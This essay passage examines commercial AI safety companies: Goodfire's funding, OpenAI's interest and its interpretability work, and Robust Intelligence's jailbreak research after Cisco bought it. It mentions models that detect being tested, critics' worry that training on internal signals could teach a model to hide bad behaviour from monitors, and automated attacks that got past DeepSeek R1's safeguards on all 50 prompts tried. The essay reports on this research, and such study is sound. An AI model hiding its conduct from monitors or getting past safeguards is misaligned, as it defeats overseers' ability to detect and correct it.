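Some researchers have tried to make safety research a business of its own. Goodfire, a public benefit corporation, raised $50 million from Menlo Ventures, Anthropic and others less than a year after its founding, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

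In an early project with Haize Labs, Goodfire altered features inside a model to look for weaknesses in its behaviour. Three papers from June 2026, after the larger funding round, cover predicting what a model will learn from its training data, detecting test awareness in models, and why larger models learn more. The work on test awareness could help regulators and the public, while the work on training data is mainly useful to developers. Goodfire also sells its methods for scientific discovery, and used them to find new signs of Alzheimer's disease in a biological model. These few titles do not show that investors changed its agenda, but its customers now include people who want better products or new medicines more than safer AI.

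The main argument for this model is that customers and investors can pay for basic research that a university might struggle to fund. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire supports this argument. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who studies neural networks at Goodfire. According to *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI's proposed takeover would have priced Goodfire at over four times its February valuation, but Goodfire's managers thought the company could be worth more if it stayed independent and sold to several developers. Here the hope of greater profit favoured independence, which also lets rival labs use the research.

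In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's chief executive, Eric Ho, argues that independent research across many labs speeds up progress. A specialist company can compare models from different labs, which no single lab could do. But it has few leading labs to sell to, and each may have to change its training systems, or reveal secrets about them, to use an outsider's method. With so few possible customers, the company has to study what they want. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's evaluation for OpenAI looks much like contract work.

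Goodfire's work on hallucinations, which used signals from inside the model to guide training, shows how commercial and public interests can diverge. Critics worry that a model trained this way could learn to hide bad behaviour from its monitors instead of stopping it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath agreed that the methods are immature and probably should not yet be used on the most advanced models. But they argued that AI is advancing too fast to ignore any possible way of controlling it, and that the risk depends on the details of the method. A customer can quickly see that a model makes fewer false statements, but may not find out for years whether it has become harder to monitor. A company that depends on sales therefore has more reason to work on reducing false statements than on keeping its models easy to monitor.

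### A safety start-up inside a larger company

Robust Intelligence was a venture-funded company that tested AI models for weaknesses. In December 2023, its researchers and colleagues at Yale published *Tree of Attacks*, which describes an automated way to write prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. Cisco, which makes networking equipment and security software, bought the company in 2024.

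The team kept publishing after the sale. In January 2025, with researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, it reported that an automated attack got past the safeguards of DeepSeek's R1 model on all 50 harmful prompts it tried. The public learned of a serious weakness in a popular model, and DeepSeek had no say over the result. Cisco had just announced a product to protect companies' AI systems, so the finding was good advertising for it. Both before and after the sale, the team studied attacks that business customers would pay to stop.
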